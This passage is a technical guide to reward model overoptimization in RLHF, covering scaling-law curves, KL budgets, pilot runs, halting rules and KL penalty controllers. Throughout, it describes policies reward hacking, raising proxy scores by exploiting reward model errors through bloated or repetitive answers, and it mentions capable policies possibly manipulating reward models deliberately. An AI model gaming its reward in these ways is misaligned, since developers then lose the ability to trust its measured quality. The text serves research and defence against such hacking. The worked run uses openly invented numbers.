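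$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R^* = \beta d^*.$$

If α = 1 and β = 0.4, for example, then α/β is 2.5 and d* is e^1.5, or 4.48. The gold reward peaks at 1.79, at a KL of 20 nats.

When d is c times d*, the gold reward as a share of its maximum is c(2 − c) for best-of-n and c(1 − log c) for RL, whatever the coefficients. The last column of the table uses the same illustrative coefficients.

| KL as a multiple of the KL at the peak | Best-of-n, share of maximum | RL, share of maximum | RL example |
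|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 75% | 85% | 1.52 at 5 nats |
| 1/2 | 91% | 95% | 1.71 at 10 nats |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 1.79 at 20 nats |
| 2 | 83% | 92% | 1.66 at 40 nats |
| 4 | 0% | 61% | 1.10 at 80 nats |

The RL peak is broad. Stopping at half the ideal KL loses 5% of the possible gain, and going to twice the ideal KL loses 8%. The gain falls to zero only at e² (about 7.4) times the ideal KL, or 148 nats in the example. For best-of-n, the gain falls to zero at four times the ideal KL.

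The position of the RL peak is hard to estimate because it depends exponentially on α/β. If the true β is 0.4, the peak is at 20 nats, but a fit that gives 0.36 would predict 35 nats, and one that gives 0.44 would predict 13. Stopping at either predicted peak would still achieve at least 95% of the maximum gold reward, because the curve is flat near the top.

### What the coefficients might represent

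Gao and colleagues relate the two coefficients to different versions of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. One version, regressional Goodhart, comes from random error. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for lucky noise. The expected gain in true quality is the gain in proxy score multiplied by

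$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

If the noise has a third of the variance of the quality, 75% of every gain in the proxy reward is real. The true reward therefore rises more slowly than the proxy, and the paper links this difference to the gap between α and the slope of the proxy reward. But this kind of noise can't make the true reward peak, because a fixed share of a growing gain also grows.

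The fall after the peak needs another explanation, most likely extremal Goodhart, in which a relationship that holds among ordinary responses breaks down among extreme ones. For example, longer answers may nearly always be better in the comparison data, so the proxy learns to reward length. Training then produces answers far longer than any in the data, and at those lengths, adding more no longer helps. Gao and colleagues expect such failures to account for most of β. Their experiments don't separate the causes, though, and noise with a different distribution could also cause the fall.

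"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also warns that its curves might not hold for policies capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately. The GPT-3 models it tested were too weak to do this.

### What moves the peak

With a larger proxy, the gold reward peaks at a higher KL and reaches a higher maximum. In the RL runs, a single value of α fitted every proxy size, and only β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. For example, with α = 1, reducing β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7 to 20 nats and raises the maximum gold reward from 1.36 to 1.79. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count.

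More preference data also raised gold scores and reduced overoptimization, once there were more than about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Four passes of training over the same comparisons did no better than one, while a single pass over four times as many did substantially better. The coefficients changed less cleanly with the amount of data than with proxy size, so the paper gives no formula for how data moves the peak.

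Aouad and colleagues proposed one in 2026. In their theory, M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. A policy that knows only the comparison data has no reason to prefer any other response, so at best it can pick the best of those 2M that suit the prompt. If a fraction p of responses suits a typical prompt, the gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1 + 2pM)}.$$

The KL ceiling of σ√(2·KL) also applies. The two ceilings meet when the KL equals log(1 + 2pM), and beyond that point more optimization can't raise the limit on true reward. If p is 0.01, they meet at 4.1 nats with 3,000 comparisons and at 8.7 nats with 300,000, so a hundred times as much data raises that limit by only about 45%.

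This theory treats the rewards of different responses as independent, so a comparison gives no information about responses outside it. Real reward models generalize, which makes the experiments more persuasive than the proof. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters from the Qwen3 family of open models, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They measured the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached with each proxy. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak reward, compared with 99.0% for log M and 80% for √M. Statistical tests on the larger proxies favored √(log M) over log M.

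Some of the benefit of more data may come from a wider range of prompts rather than from the number of comparisons, because the study added data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each. Its smallest dataset covered only two prompts. Best-of-n stopped at n = 8,192, or 8 nats, so the study couldn't locate a peak at a higher KL. The theory proves that a well-chosen set of comparisons can bring the gain within a constant factor of the limit, which explains why the true reward stops rising but not why it falls.

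In their 2022 experiments, Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The gap between proxy and gold rewards was also nearly the same. This surprised them, because they had thought a larger policy might exploit the proxy sooner. They got similar results with a much larger proxy, but two policy sizes aren't enough to establish a rule. Çağatan and Akgün conclude instead that how far KL can rise before quality suffers depends on the model, because only one of their three model sizes overoptimized severely at similar KLs.

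Retraining the reward model partway through should also move the peak. Suppose a team trains in k rounds, each covering a distance d/k with a new reward model. If α and β are the same in every round and the distances add up, the total gold reward is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k).$$

The peak then moves to k times the original d*, and the maximum reward also becomes k times as large. In the example, four rounds would raise the maximum from 1.79 to 7.2 and put the peak at 321 nats. These figures are far too optimistic, because later rounds probably have less left to gain and the distances add up fully only if every round moves the policy in the same direction. Gao and colleagues also expect the formula to fail once k is large enough.

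### Why RL uses more KL than best-of-n

Gao and colleagues found that both improvement in the gold reward and overoptimization took far more KL with RL than with best-of-n. PPO's updates build on one another, and many change the text without raising the reward. Best-of-n always samples from the original model and selects only by proxy score.

A KL limit that suits best-of-n can be useless for PPO, and vice versa. Suppose that the correlation ρ between the reward and the log-ratio is 0.3 in a PPO run, and that the gold reward peaks once the proxy reward has risen by 3.24 standard deviations. Best-of-n reaches that point at n = 1,000, with a KL of 5.9 nats. PPO's gain is √2·ρσ·d, so it needs a d of 7.6, or a KL of 58 nats. A limit of 5.9 nats would stop PPO after a proxy gain of only about one standard deviation, while a limit of 58 nats would never stop best-of-n, because reaching it would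 take about e⁵⁹ samples.

The two methods look more alike, though not identical, when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward instead of KL. Early on, RL needed a larger rise in proxy reward than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, but its gold reward eventually peaked higher. RL's higher KL therefore doesn't mean its responses are worse.

### Training directly on preferences

Many developers skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on human comparisons. The best-known method is direct preference optimization (DPO). It starts from the tilted policy, which maximizes reward minus a KL penalty, and solves for the reward:

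$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \text{a constant for each prompt}.$$

Here β is the coefficient of the KL penalty, and β times the log-ratio acts as an implicit reward. The constant cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, so DPO can train the policy to give the preferred response a higher log-ratio than the rejected one.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested whether these methods also overoptimize. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of β. In place of the gold reward, they used a win rate, which measured how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summaries of 256 held-out posts to the summaries in the dataset.

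With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as KL increased. Runs with a weak KL penalty often did best after a quarter of a pass through the data, then got worse as KL kept growing. IPO overoptimized less than the other two. Model size mattered more than it had in the 2022 experiments. The 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher KLs at the same settings and began to overoptimize almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to it. A smaller test on a different dataset with Gemma 2, a newer 2-billion-parameter model, showed the same general pattern.

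The RL formula, d(α − β log d), fitted these win rates with about half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. But a quadratic curve in d, which is the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the RL formula. The results therefore mostly show that d is a better horizontal axis than KL, and they don't distinguish between the two formulas. Neither formula can hold at very high KL, because both eventually become negative and a win rate can't. *RePO* (2025) obtained a good fit with the logarithmic formula after replacing d with the average gap in implicit reward between preferred and rejected responses, so the curve's shape isn't unique to KL.

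Rafailov and colleagues explain that a method with no separate reward model can still overoptimize because a finite set of comparisons leaves many responses unconstrained. Suppose there are three possible responses, A, B and C, and the data contains one comparison that favors A over B and another that favors B over A. The DPO loss is lowest when A and B have equal log-ratios, whatever their total probability. A policy could therefore move nearly all its probability to C, which nobody has judged, without increasing the loss. The usual training metrics may not reveal overoptimization. For DPO and SLiC, the implicit reward's accuracy in predicting the preferred response had little or no correlation with the win rate.

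### Results with newer models

The relation between KL and true reward can depend on how the policy is trained, even among RL methods. In the 2022 experiments, the gold reward at a given KL was the same whatever the KL penalty. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues trained Pythia and Qwen 2.5 models with GRPO to summarize Reddit posts, and scored the summaries with an 8-billion-parameter gold model. Some runs periodically replaced the reference model with the current policy. For the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, these runs had higher gold scores than runs with a fixed reference, whatever the strength of the penalty. Their summaries won 78% of gold-model comparisons with the reference summaries, compared with 62% for ordinary GRPO.

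Ackermann and colleagues attribute the improvement to flatter optima, where small changes to the weights barely change the proxy reward and the proxy tends to be more accurate. If they are right, two policies at the same KL can differ in quality because one is in a region where the proxy is more accurate. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, however, ordinary GRPO did about as well, at 82.5% against 82.0%.

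Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, replaced the numerical reward model with a language model that picks the better of two stories. They trained Qwen3 policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters using online DPO, which repeatedly samples new pairs of responses from the current policy. The gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter model that agreed with Reddit votes on 79% of held-out story pairs. In one run with a 4-billion-parameter policy, the gold rating rose to 803 Elo points and then fell to 501. On the usual Elo scale, that 302-point drop means the judge would prefer the earlier policy's stories about 85% of the time.

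This study also casts doubt on using held-out accuracy to predict how well a proxy will withstand optimization. Gao and colleagues had suggested that two reward models with the same validation loss might be equally robust, and found weak evidence for this. Raychev and colleagues found that judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on fixed pairs of stories than judges that answered immediately. Yet policies trained against the less accurate judges reached higher peak gold ratings in seven of eight matched comparisons. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the reasoning itself may not explain the result.

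These newer results support the general pattern that true quality rises and then falls as KL grows, but they don't give new values of α and β for RL. Aouad and colleagues tested only best-of-n and reweighted samples, and Raychev and colleagues used online DPO. The evidence for the logarithmic curve in RL still comes mainly from PPO runs with GPT-3 models. The 20-nat peak in the example was calculated from coefficients chosen for illustration, not measured in a model.

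## Choosing a KL budget and deciding when to halt

A KL budget is the largest KL a run may reach before the developer halts or reviews it. The right budget depends on the KL at which true quality peaks, which varies with the reward model, the preference data and the training algorithm. The developer therefore has to measure the peak for each training recipe rather than copy a number from another project.

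### Measuring the peak with a pilot run

1. Choose a judge of quality that training does not optimize, such as a group of people or a model trained on other data.
2. Run a pilot with the settings planned for the main run, and let it continue until the judge's score has clearly fallen.
3. Save checkpoints at equal intervals of d.
4. Have the judge score responses to held-out prompts from every checkpoint and from the original model.
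5. Fit the curve for the method in use, which for reinforcement learning is R = d(α − β log d), and find its peak.
6. Set the budget below the peak.
7. Repeat the pilot after any change to the reward model, the preference data or the algorithm.

Bai and colleagues describe crowdworker comparisons of policy snapshots as the rigorous way to test a reward model's robustness. When they ran such a test, the policy improved a good deal during training, but its ratings from crowdworkers didn't match what the reward model's scores predicted. These tests are expensive because measuring a win rate with a standard error of 1.6 percentage points takes 1,000 comparisons per checkpoint, or 10,000 for ten checkpoints.

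Judging checkpoints with a second model is much cheaper than having people do it, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* warns that the results may not carry over to people, because reward models tend to make the same mistakes as each other. A sensible compromise is to score every checkpoint with a model and have people compare the few around the apparent peak in score.

A judge's scores also become less reliable as a developer uses them to make more choices. If ten checkpoints are equally good and each score has a standard error of 1.6 points, the highest-scoring one will look about 2.5 points better than it is, on average. Using a fresh set of prompts for the final comparison avoids this.

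Equal intervals of d spread the checkpoints evenly along the curve. In a pilot that reaches 100 nats, ten equal intervals of d put checkpoints at 1, 4, 9 and 16 nats, and so on. Ten equal intervals of KL would put the first checkpoint at 10 nats, where d is already 3.2, leaving the first third of the curve without checkpoints. If d grows linearly with training steps, the developer can space checkpoints evenly in d by saving at a fixed step interval. Otherwise, the developer can save often and keep the checkpoints closest to the intended values.

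The fit is an ordinary least-squares regression of the score on d and d·log d, with no constant term. Dividing by d first gives a straight line, R/d = α − β log d, which is convenient for plotting, but the division magnifies the noise in the earliest scores. The formula is unreliable near d = 0, so checkpoints with d much below 1 are best left out. If the judge's scores are win rates, the developer should convert them to log-odds, since a win rate can't rise above 100%.

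One pilot is weak evidence, because runs with identical settings can differ. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied when reward hacking (raising the score without doing the task properly) takes over in reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The step at which this happened varied substantially between training recipes and between repeated runs, and the initial hacking rate didn't determine it. They therefore predict a distribution of onset steps for each recipe instead of a single step. They also used their simulator to search for better orderings of the same training scenarios, and found some that allowed 96.6% longer training without hacking. Even a change in data order can therefore justify a new pilot. These runs didn't use a learned reward model, but there is no obvious reason to expect runs with one to be more consistent.

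A pilot can take more training steps than the main run. If d grows linearly with training steps and the main run will stop at d = 4, a pilot that continues to d = 10 takes two and a half times as many steps. A developer who plans only one run can skip the budget, train past the peak and keep the best checkpoint. A budget is more useful when a team will use the same recipe many times, or when human evaluation is too slow to guide a run in progress.

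### How much margin to leave

Stopping well before the peak gives up little of the gain. On the reinforcement learning curve, a run that stops at c times d\*, the value of d at the peak, keeps a share c(1 − log c) of the peak gain, whatever α and β are. Stopping at half of d\* therefore keeps (1 + log 2)/2, or about 85%, of the peak gain and uses a quarter of the KL. On the best-of-n curve, stopping at half the d of that curve's peak keeps 75%.

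Overshooting loses more of the gain than undershooting, since a run that goes to twice the peak's d keeps only 61% of the peak gain. It is therefore better to aim low when the location of the peak is uncertain. If the error in the estimate of log d\* is normally distributed with standard deviation s, averaging c(1 − log c) over that error shows that the expected gain is highest when the run stops at e^(−s²) times the estimated d\*.

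| Typical error in the estimated peak KL | s | Best stopping point, share of estimated d\* | Share of estimated peak KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 1.6 | 0.25 | 94% | 88% |
| Factor of 2.7 | 0.50 | 78% | 61% |
| Factor of 5.3 | 0.83 | 50% | 25% |

By this calculation, a budget of a quarter of the peak's KL is right only when the estimate is very poor. But the calculation counts only the quality the judge measures. Drift can also weaken skills that nobody tests, and the judge may make some of the same errors as the reward model, in which case the real peak comes earlier than the measured one. Half the peak's KL seems reasonable when several pilots give similar results, and a quarter when there has been only one.

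### Comparing two reward models

An experiment by Bai and colleagues suggests a halting signal that needs no new labels. They split their comparison data in half and used one half to train the reward models that the policies were optimized against. They trained each policy size against a 52-billion-parameter reward model and, separately, against a reward model of its own size. Throughout training, they scored every policy with seven test reward models of different sizes, trained on the other half of the data.

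In every case, the training and test reward models gave similar scores at first. Later the training model gave higher scores than the test model, which suggests that the policy had begun to exploit errors specific to the training model. Larger reward models were more robust, and policies trained against small ones eventually scored poorly on the 52-billion-parameter model.

The comparison works like a validation check in supervised learning. It is time to stop when the test score levels off while the training score continues to rise. A gap between the two scores isn't by itself a reason to halt, because the test score may still be rising, just more slowly.

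The main weakness is that the two models may share errors, which is why Bai and colleagues call their experiments inconclusive. Suppose each model's score is the sum of true quality, an error common to both models and an error of its own. Let these be independent and normally distributed, with variances of 1, 0.5 and 0.5. If selection raises the first model's score by 4 points, the second model's score rises by 3 points and true quality by only 2. The 1-point gap between the models is then only half the amount by which the first model overstates the improvement. If both models have learned from the same labelers that longer answers are better, their scores can rise together as the answers become bloated.

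Disagreement between two reward models is good evidence that something is wrong with a run, but their agreement is only weak evidence that the run is healthy, because they can share errors. Training the test reward model from a different base network should remove some of these errors, and using different labelers should remove more.

Splitting the data also means that each reward model trains on only half of it, which makes both easier to exploit. One solution is to use the split models in the pilot and then train the final reward model on all the data. The final model's peak should come somewhat later, so a budget taken from the pilot is conservative.

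An average score can also hide a peak on one type of prompt. At an earlier stage of the project, Bai and colleagues found that many of their policies gave the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed any displeasure. To see why, they compared the policy's scores with the range of scores in the comparison data. On prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, the policy's scores were in the upper tail of that range, where the reward model had few training examples, but on ordinary requests for help they were well inside it. The policy was already overoptimized for harmlessness while it still had room to improve in helpfulness, so no single KL budget could suit both.

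The team partly fixed this by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. A developer can make the same comparison at any checkpoint without a second reward model. Developers should also plot the judge's scores separately for each kind of prompt.

### How the budget should grow with preference data

More preference data makes the proxy reward more reliable, which should allow a larger budget. Aouad and colleagues combine their two limits on true reward, one from KL and one from data, into a rule for how much larger. True reward grows at best in proportion to

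$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)},$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget. The rule therefore sets K close to log(pM), where p is again the fraction of responses that suit a typical prompt.

The budget therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Doubling the comparisons adds log 2, or 0.69 nats, and collecting ten times as many adds 2.3 nats. A team that doubled its KL budget because it had doubled its data would set the budget much too high.

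The rule is less helpful for choosing the first budget, because p is an idealized quantity that nobody knows how to measure, and a tenfold error in p shifts the answer by 2.3 nats. The theory also leaves a wide range. In the earlier example with 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, the limit was 8.7 nats, but the theory guarantees continued growth in the achievable gain only up to log(p√(2M)), which is 2.0 nats.

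These figures also assume that all of the optimizer's KL goes toward raising the reward. If the correlation ρ between the reward and the log-ratio were only 0.3 in a PPO run, each doubling of the data would add 7.7 nats instead of 0.69. No experiment has tested this extrapolation from the theory.

Experiments by Aouad and colleagues support slow growth. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, up to 300,000 comparisons, and prompts from Arena, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The ten settings differed in the size of the proxy (0.6 to 4 billion parameters), the optimization method, and whether the labels had noise, which changed about a third of them.

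In all ten settings, the highest true reward was nearly linear in √(log M), with R² between 0.947 and 0.992. The theory assumes that gold scores are Gaussian, but their distributions had a longer tail of low scores on all four prompts examined, so the pattern doesn't seem to depend on that assumption.

The evidence for the square root is weaker. With noisy labels and the smallest proxy, log M fitted very slightly better than √(log M), with R² values of 0.954 and 0.951 respectively for best-of-n. The fits are close because the two curves have nearly the same shape between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. When scaled to start and end at the same points, they differ by at most about 4% of the total rise.

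A more serious limitation is that Aouad and colleagues never trained a policy with reinforcement learning. They leave this, along with tests on human preferences, to future work. Their fits also describe the height of the peak in true reward, not the KL where it occurs, so the rule for the budget comes from the theory alone. The rule is a useful guide to how far to adjust an existing budget when the dataset grows, but the final number should still come from a new pilot.

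### Limits and halting rules in use

Published KL limits usually come from experience with one setup. In *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation*, de Langis, Koo and Kang (2024) discarded any run that finished above 20 nats because, in their experience, higher values coincided with repetitive reward hacking. They were training the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to write in combinations of styles, such as negative and informal. Each prompt was the first four words of a tweet, film review or encyclopedia article, and style classifiers provided the reward. They used PPO with a KL penalty and updated only a small set of added weights.

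The 20-nat limit was a filter for choosing between runs and did not come from an experiment on where quality peaks. It may have been a good choice for that task, since a model can easily satisfy a style classifier by repeating a few words, but there is no reason to think it would suit a chat assistant. Bai and colleagues trained useful assistants whose KL could go far above 20 nats but stayed below 100, while Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 6 and 10 nats on continuations of 24 tokens.

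Response length alone could produce differences of this size. If two runs each end at a drift of 0.1 nats per token, the one with 50-token responses ends at 5 nats per response and the one with 1,000-token responses ends at 100. A limit of 20 nats per response would never stop the first run, but would stop the second before it reached half its final d.

Dividing the limit by response length doesn't make it universal either. The peak also depends on the reward model's accuracy and on how much KL the algorithm wastes, neither of which is determined by length. Model size may matter as well. Çağatan and Akgün's penalized 6.9-billion-parameter model trained stably with only a small KL, so it might never have reached a limit taken from one of their other models.

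Some stopping rules depend on how fast KL grows instead of how large it is. *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stops a trial if KL grows by more than a set percentage per step for several steps in a row. It also stops trials whose training reward falls quickly or stays at zero. These rules are meant to end bad trials before they use much compute in a hyperparameter search, and their thresholds are strict to avoid stopping promising ones.

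A rule like this can catch instability but not slow drift. In a steady run, KL grows with the square of the number of steps, so it rises by 21% per step at step 10 but only 2% at step 100. A 5% threshold would be exceeded throughout the first 40 steps of a healthy run, but after that the run could drift indefinitely without reaching it. A developer who uses a growth rule should ignore the start of the run and also limit the total KL.

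Signals other than KL can also be used to decide when to halt. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses a reward-hacking detector called MOP. On a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, with GPT-4 as the judge, stopping this way substantially improved the results of an ordinary reward model, and the stopped policy also beat one trained with a KL penalty. The paper's explanation is that the penalty restricts the policy even where movement would be harmless. Because the comparison was with a penalty, it doesn't show that the detector would beat a well-chosen KL budget.

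Çağatan and Akgün noticed another possible signal in their maximum-entropy runs. The entropy bonus, which measures how unlikely the policy's own responses are under the policy, fell over time in stable runs and rose in overoptimized ones. Logging it takes little compute because it doesn't require the original model. But this is only a correlation, seen in runs that explicitly rewarded entropy, so it may not hold in other runs.

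### When KL overshoots and comes back

A hard limit can end a run that would soon have recovered. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares ordinary RLHF, which gives the whole reward at the end of a response, with a method that divides the reward among the tokens using the reward model's attention weights, which show how much each token influenced the score.

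Under ordinary RLHF, KL overshot and then fell back, so the plot of reward against KL was hook-shaped. The paper notes that an early-stopping rule could end training while KL was still rising, before the policy had settled. Spreading the reward over the tokens made the path smoother and gave a higher reward at almost every KL.

All of these runs had a KL penalty, which probably explains why KL came back down. Without a penalty, usually nothing pulls the policy back toward the original model, so a run that crosses its limit will most likely keep drifting. A run without a penalty should therefore stop as soon as it reaches its KL budget, while a run with one should have some room to recover.

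Two limits can provide that room. When KL passes the budget, the developer saves a checkpoint, has the judge score it and lets the run continue for a fixed number of steps. If KL is still over budget after those steps, or if it reaches a second, higher limit, the developer stops the run. The peak measured in the pilot is a natural choice for the higher limit. If KL falls back within the budget, the policy needs a new evaluation, because it may be quite different from the policy that had the same KL earlier in the run.

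Sampling noise shouldn't cause many false alarms. At 16 nats, the KL measured on 1,000 responses has a standard error of about 0.18 nats if the prompts stay the same. A reading several nats over the budget therefore means the KL really is over the budget, even if only temporarily.

### Collecting new preferences

When quality has peaked and still isn't good enough, more training against the same reward model won't help, but a better reward model might. The formula for k rounds in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* predicts that, at the same total d, fresh preferences and a new reward model in each round raise the true reward by

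$$\beta d \log k.$$

With β = 0.4 and d = 4, two rounds would gain 1.1 points over one, and each further doubling of the number of rounds would add another 1.1. This gain comes only from the loss term β log d, which restarts from a small d in each round. New rounds don't recover the reward lost to ordinary label noise, because that noise affects α.

The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances can be summed across rounds. Both assumptions are probably too optimistic. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) describes a way to study repeated rounds without human labels, using preferences from a gold reward model much larger than the proxies. A developer could use the same design to estimate α and β for each round.

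Bai and colleagues trained in repeated rounds, updating their models about once a week. In each round, they deployed their best policy, collected crowdworkers' comparisons of its responses, and trained new reward models on the old and new data combined. They wanted to give the reward model examples of high-scoring responses, where it had been least reliable.

They also ran a controlled test of two policies trained with identical settings. One policy's reward model learned from about 44,000 comparisons from early in data collection. The other's learned from the same number, split evenly among early data, data from best-of-n sampling and data from RLHF policies. Crowdworkers preferred the policy whose reward model learned from the mixture.

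The amount of data was the same, so it can't explain the improvement. Adding distances together wouldn't explain it either, because the team trained a new policy each time instead of continuing with the old one. The result is good evidence that fresh comparisons help, but it doesn't test the formula. It also shows a limit of the rule that ties the budget to log M. Adding 15,000 comparisons to 44,000 raises log M by only 0.29, but the new comparisons may be worth much more than that if they cover responses the reward model has never seen.

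The final reward model was less accurate on data from later rounds because good responses are harder to tell apart. It picked the preferred response 74% of the time on early data, 70% on best-of-n data and 67% on data from the RLHF policies. RLHF also makes a policy's responses less varied, which limits what the next reward model can learn. Bai and colleagues partly avoided this by collecting comparisons from several snapshots at once, taken from different rounds and points in training.

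### Deciding what to do, with a worked run

At each checkpoint, the developer can continue, pause to evaluate, roll back or collect new preferences. In the table, "rising" and "falling" mean changes clearly larger than the standard error.

| KL | Independent judge's score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Below budget, growing steadily | Rising | Continue |
| Below budget, with a jump or upward bend | Any | Pause and read responses, then roll back if they show a fault |
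| At budget, no KL penalty | Rising | Pause for human evaluation |
| Above budget, with a KL penalty | Rising | Continue for a fixed number of steps, then pause if KL hasn't returned |
| Any | Level at two checkpoints in a row | Pause for human evaluation |
| Any | Falling at two checkpoints in a row | Roll back to the best checkpoint |
| Near the peak | Best checkpoint still not good enough | Collect new preferences |

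Rolling back recovers lost quality but doesn't change the KL at which quality peaks. If the developer resumes with the same reward model and settings, the policy will probably lose quality again at about the same KL, so the developer has to change the reward model or the settings first.

The following run, with invented numbers, shows how the decisions fit together. The judge is a second reward model trained on other people's comparisons, and a one-point lead in its score again means a 73% chance of being preferred. In a pilot with no KL penalty, it gives these scores:

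| d | KL (nats) | Gain in judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.90 |
| 6 | 36 | 2.20 |
| 8 | 64 | 2.18 |
| 10 | 100 | 2.12 |

Least squares gives α = 0.896 and β = 0.298, so the gain peaks at 2.2 points when d = 7.4, a KL of 55 nats. A second pilot with a different random seed peaks at d = 5.6, or 31 nats. The developer sets the budget at 16 nats, about half the lower of the two KLs. According to the fitted curves, stopping there would have kept 87% of the first pilot's peak gain and 95% of the second's.

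The main run reaches 9 nats with a gain of 1.7 points, and the developer continues. At the next check, KL should be about 10.6 nats, but it is 14. The developer pauses the run, reads 200 responses and finds that several repeat one phrase until they reach the length cap. They roll back to the 9-nat checkpoint and lower the learning rate, and KL then rises smoothly to 16 nats.

The judge's score is now up 1.9 points and still rising, so the developer pauses for a human evaluation. The fitted curve predicts that people will prefer the 16-nat policy to the 9-nat one 56% of the time. In 1,000 comparisons, they prefer it 51% of the time, with a standard error of 1.6 points. The judge's score apparently overstates the recent gains, so the developer keeps the 9-nat checkpoint.

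If that checkpoint isn't good enough, the developer should next collect comparisons of its responses and train a new reward model. The old curve predicted that moving from d = 3 to d = 4 would add 0.23 points. With a new reward model, the same move would start a new curve and add α, or 0.90 points, under the assumptions behind the formula for k rounds. The developer should expect a smaller gain, because people found almost no improvement where the old curve predicted one. They should also run a new pilot before setting the next budget.

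## Holding KL down with penalties, controllers and resets

A KL budget ends a run that has drifted too far, while a KL penalty discourages drift during training by lowering the reward as KL grows. Penalties are easy to get wrong because the same setting can lead to different amounts of drift, and some common ways of coding the penalty don't reduce KL at all.

### The penalized objective

Ziegler and colleagues replaced the reward model's score r with

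$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}.$$

Averaged over the policy's responses, the subtracted term is β times the KL. Training therefore maximizes the average score minus β·KL.

The coefficient β is the number of reward points subtracted for each nat of KL divergence. At β = 0.1, a change that adds 5 nats improves the objective only if it raises the average score by more than half a point. The penalty's relative strength depends on the reward's scale, so multiplying every score by ten without changing β makes the penalty ten times weaker relative to the reward. To keep the scale constant, Ziegler and colleagues normalized each reward model so that its scores for the original model's responses had mean 0 and variance 1.

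"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" uses a KL penalty to keep the policy's responses varied and within the range where the reward model is accurate. In the paper's style tasks, labelers judged only style, so the penalty also had to keep the continuations coherent and on topic.

In theory β determines the best policy, which is the exponentially tilted one. It doesn't determine the KL a real run reaches, which is why runs with equal β and different seeds could end far apart. Suppose the reward rises by √2·ρσd, as before, and the policy stops drifting once another nat costs more than it earns. Its KL is then

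$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{\rho^2\sigma^2}{2\beta^2}.$$

With σ = 1 and β = 0.1, a run with ρ = 0.3 would stop at 4.5 nats and a run with ρ = 0.4 at 8 nats. Ziegler and colleagues don't explain the differences between their seeds, but a modest difference in how efficiently runs turn KL into reward would be enough to produce them.

### An adaptive controller for β

For some experiments they chose a target KL and let a controller adjust β to reach it. Each update has four steps:

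1. Measure the KL of the current policy from the original model.
2. Subtract the target and divide by the target, which gives the relative error.
3. Clip the error to between −0.2 and 0.2.
4. Multiply β by 1 plus 0.1 times the clipped error.

Write K for the measured KL, τ for the target and e for the clipped error. Then

$$\beta_{\text{new}} = (1 + 0.1\,e)\,\beta_{\text{old}}, \qquad e = \min\!\big(0.2,\ \max(-0.2,\ K/\tau - 1)\big).$$

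If the target is 6 nats and the measured KL is 9 nats, the relative error is 0.5. Clipping reduces it to 0.2, so β rises by 2%, for example from 0.100 to 0.102. A KL of 60 nats would have the same effect. At 6.6 nats, the error is 0.1, so it isn't clipped, and β rises by 1%.

Clipping stops one unusual batch from changing β much. Multiplying β, instead of adding a fixed amount to it, keeps it positive and changes it by the same proportion whether it is 0.001 or 1.

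The controller is slow, since doubling β takes at least 35 updates and raising it tenfold takes 116. At the start of a run, KL is zero and the error is −1 before clipping, so β falls by 2% per update until KL reaches 4.8 nats. If that takes 100 updates, β drops to 13% of its initial value, and it keeps falling until KL passes 6. The penalty can then be too weak to keep KL from overshooting, and β needs many updates to recover. Holding β constant until KL approaches the target, or setting a minimum value for β, should prevent most of this overshoot.

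Zhu, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment*, report a run in which adaptive control went wrong. They used PPO and this controller, with an initial β of 0.05, to train a 125-million-parameter Pythia model on the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons of Bai and colleagues. The reward began to fall midway through the run. A run without KL control reached a higher reward at a much higher KL.

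They explain that the policy had moved so far from the original model that the penalty dominated the reward. The optimizer could then gain more by reducing KL than by improving responses. The controller would make this worse, because it keeps raising β while KL is above the target.

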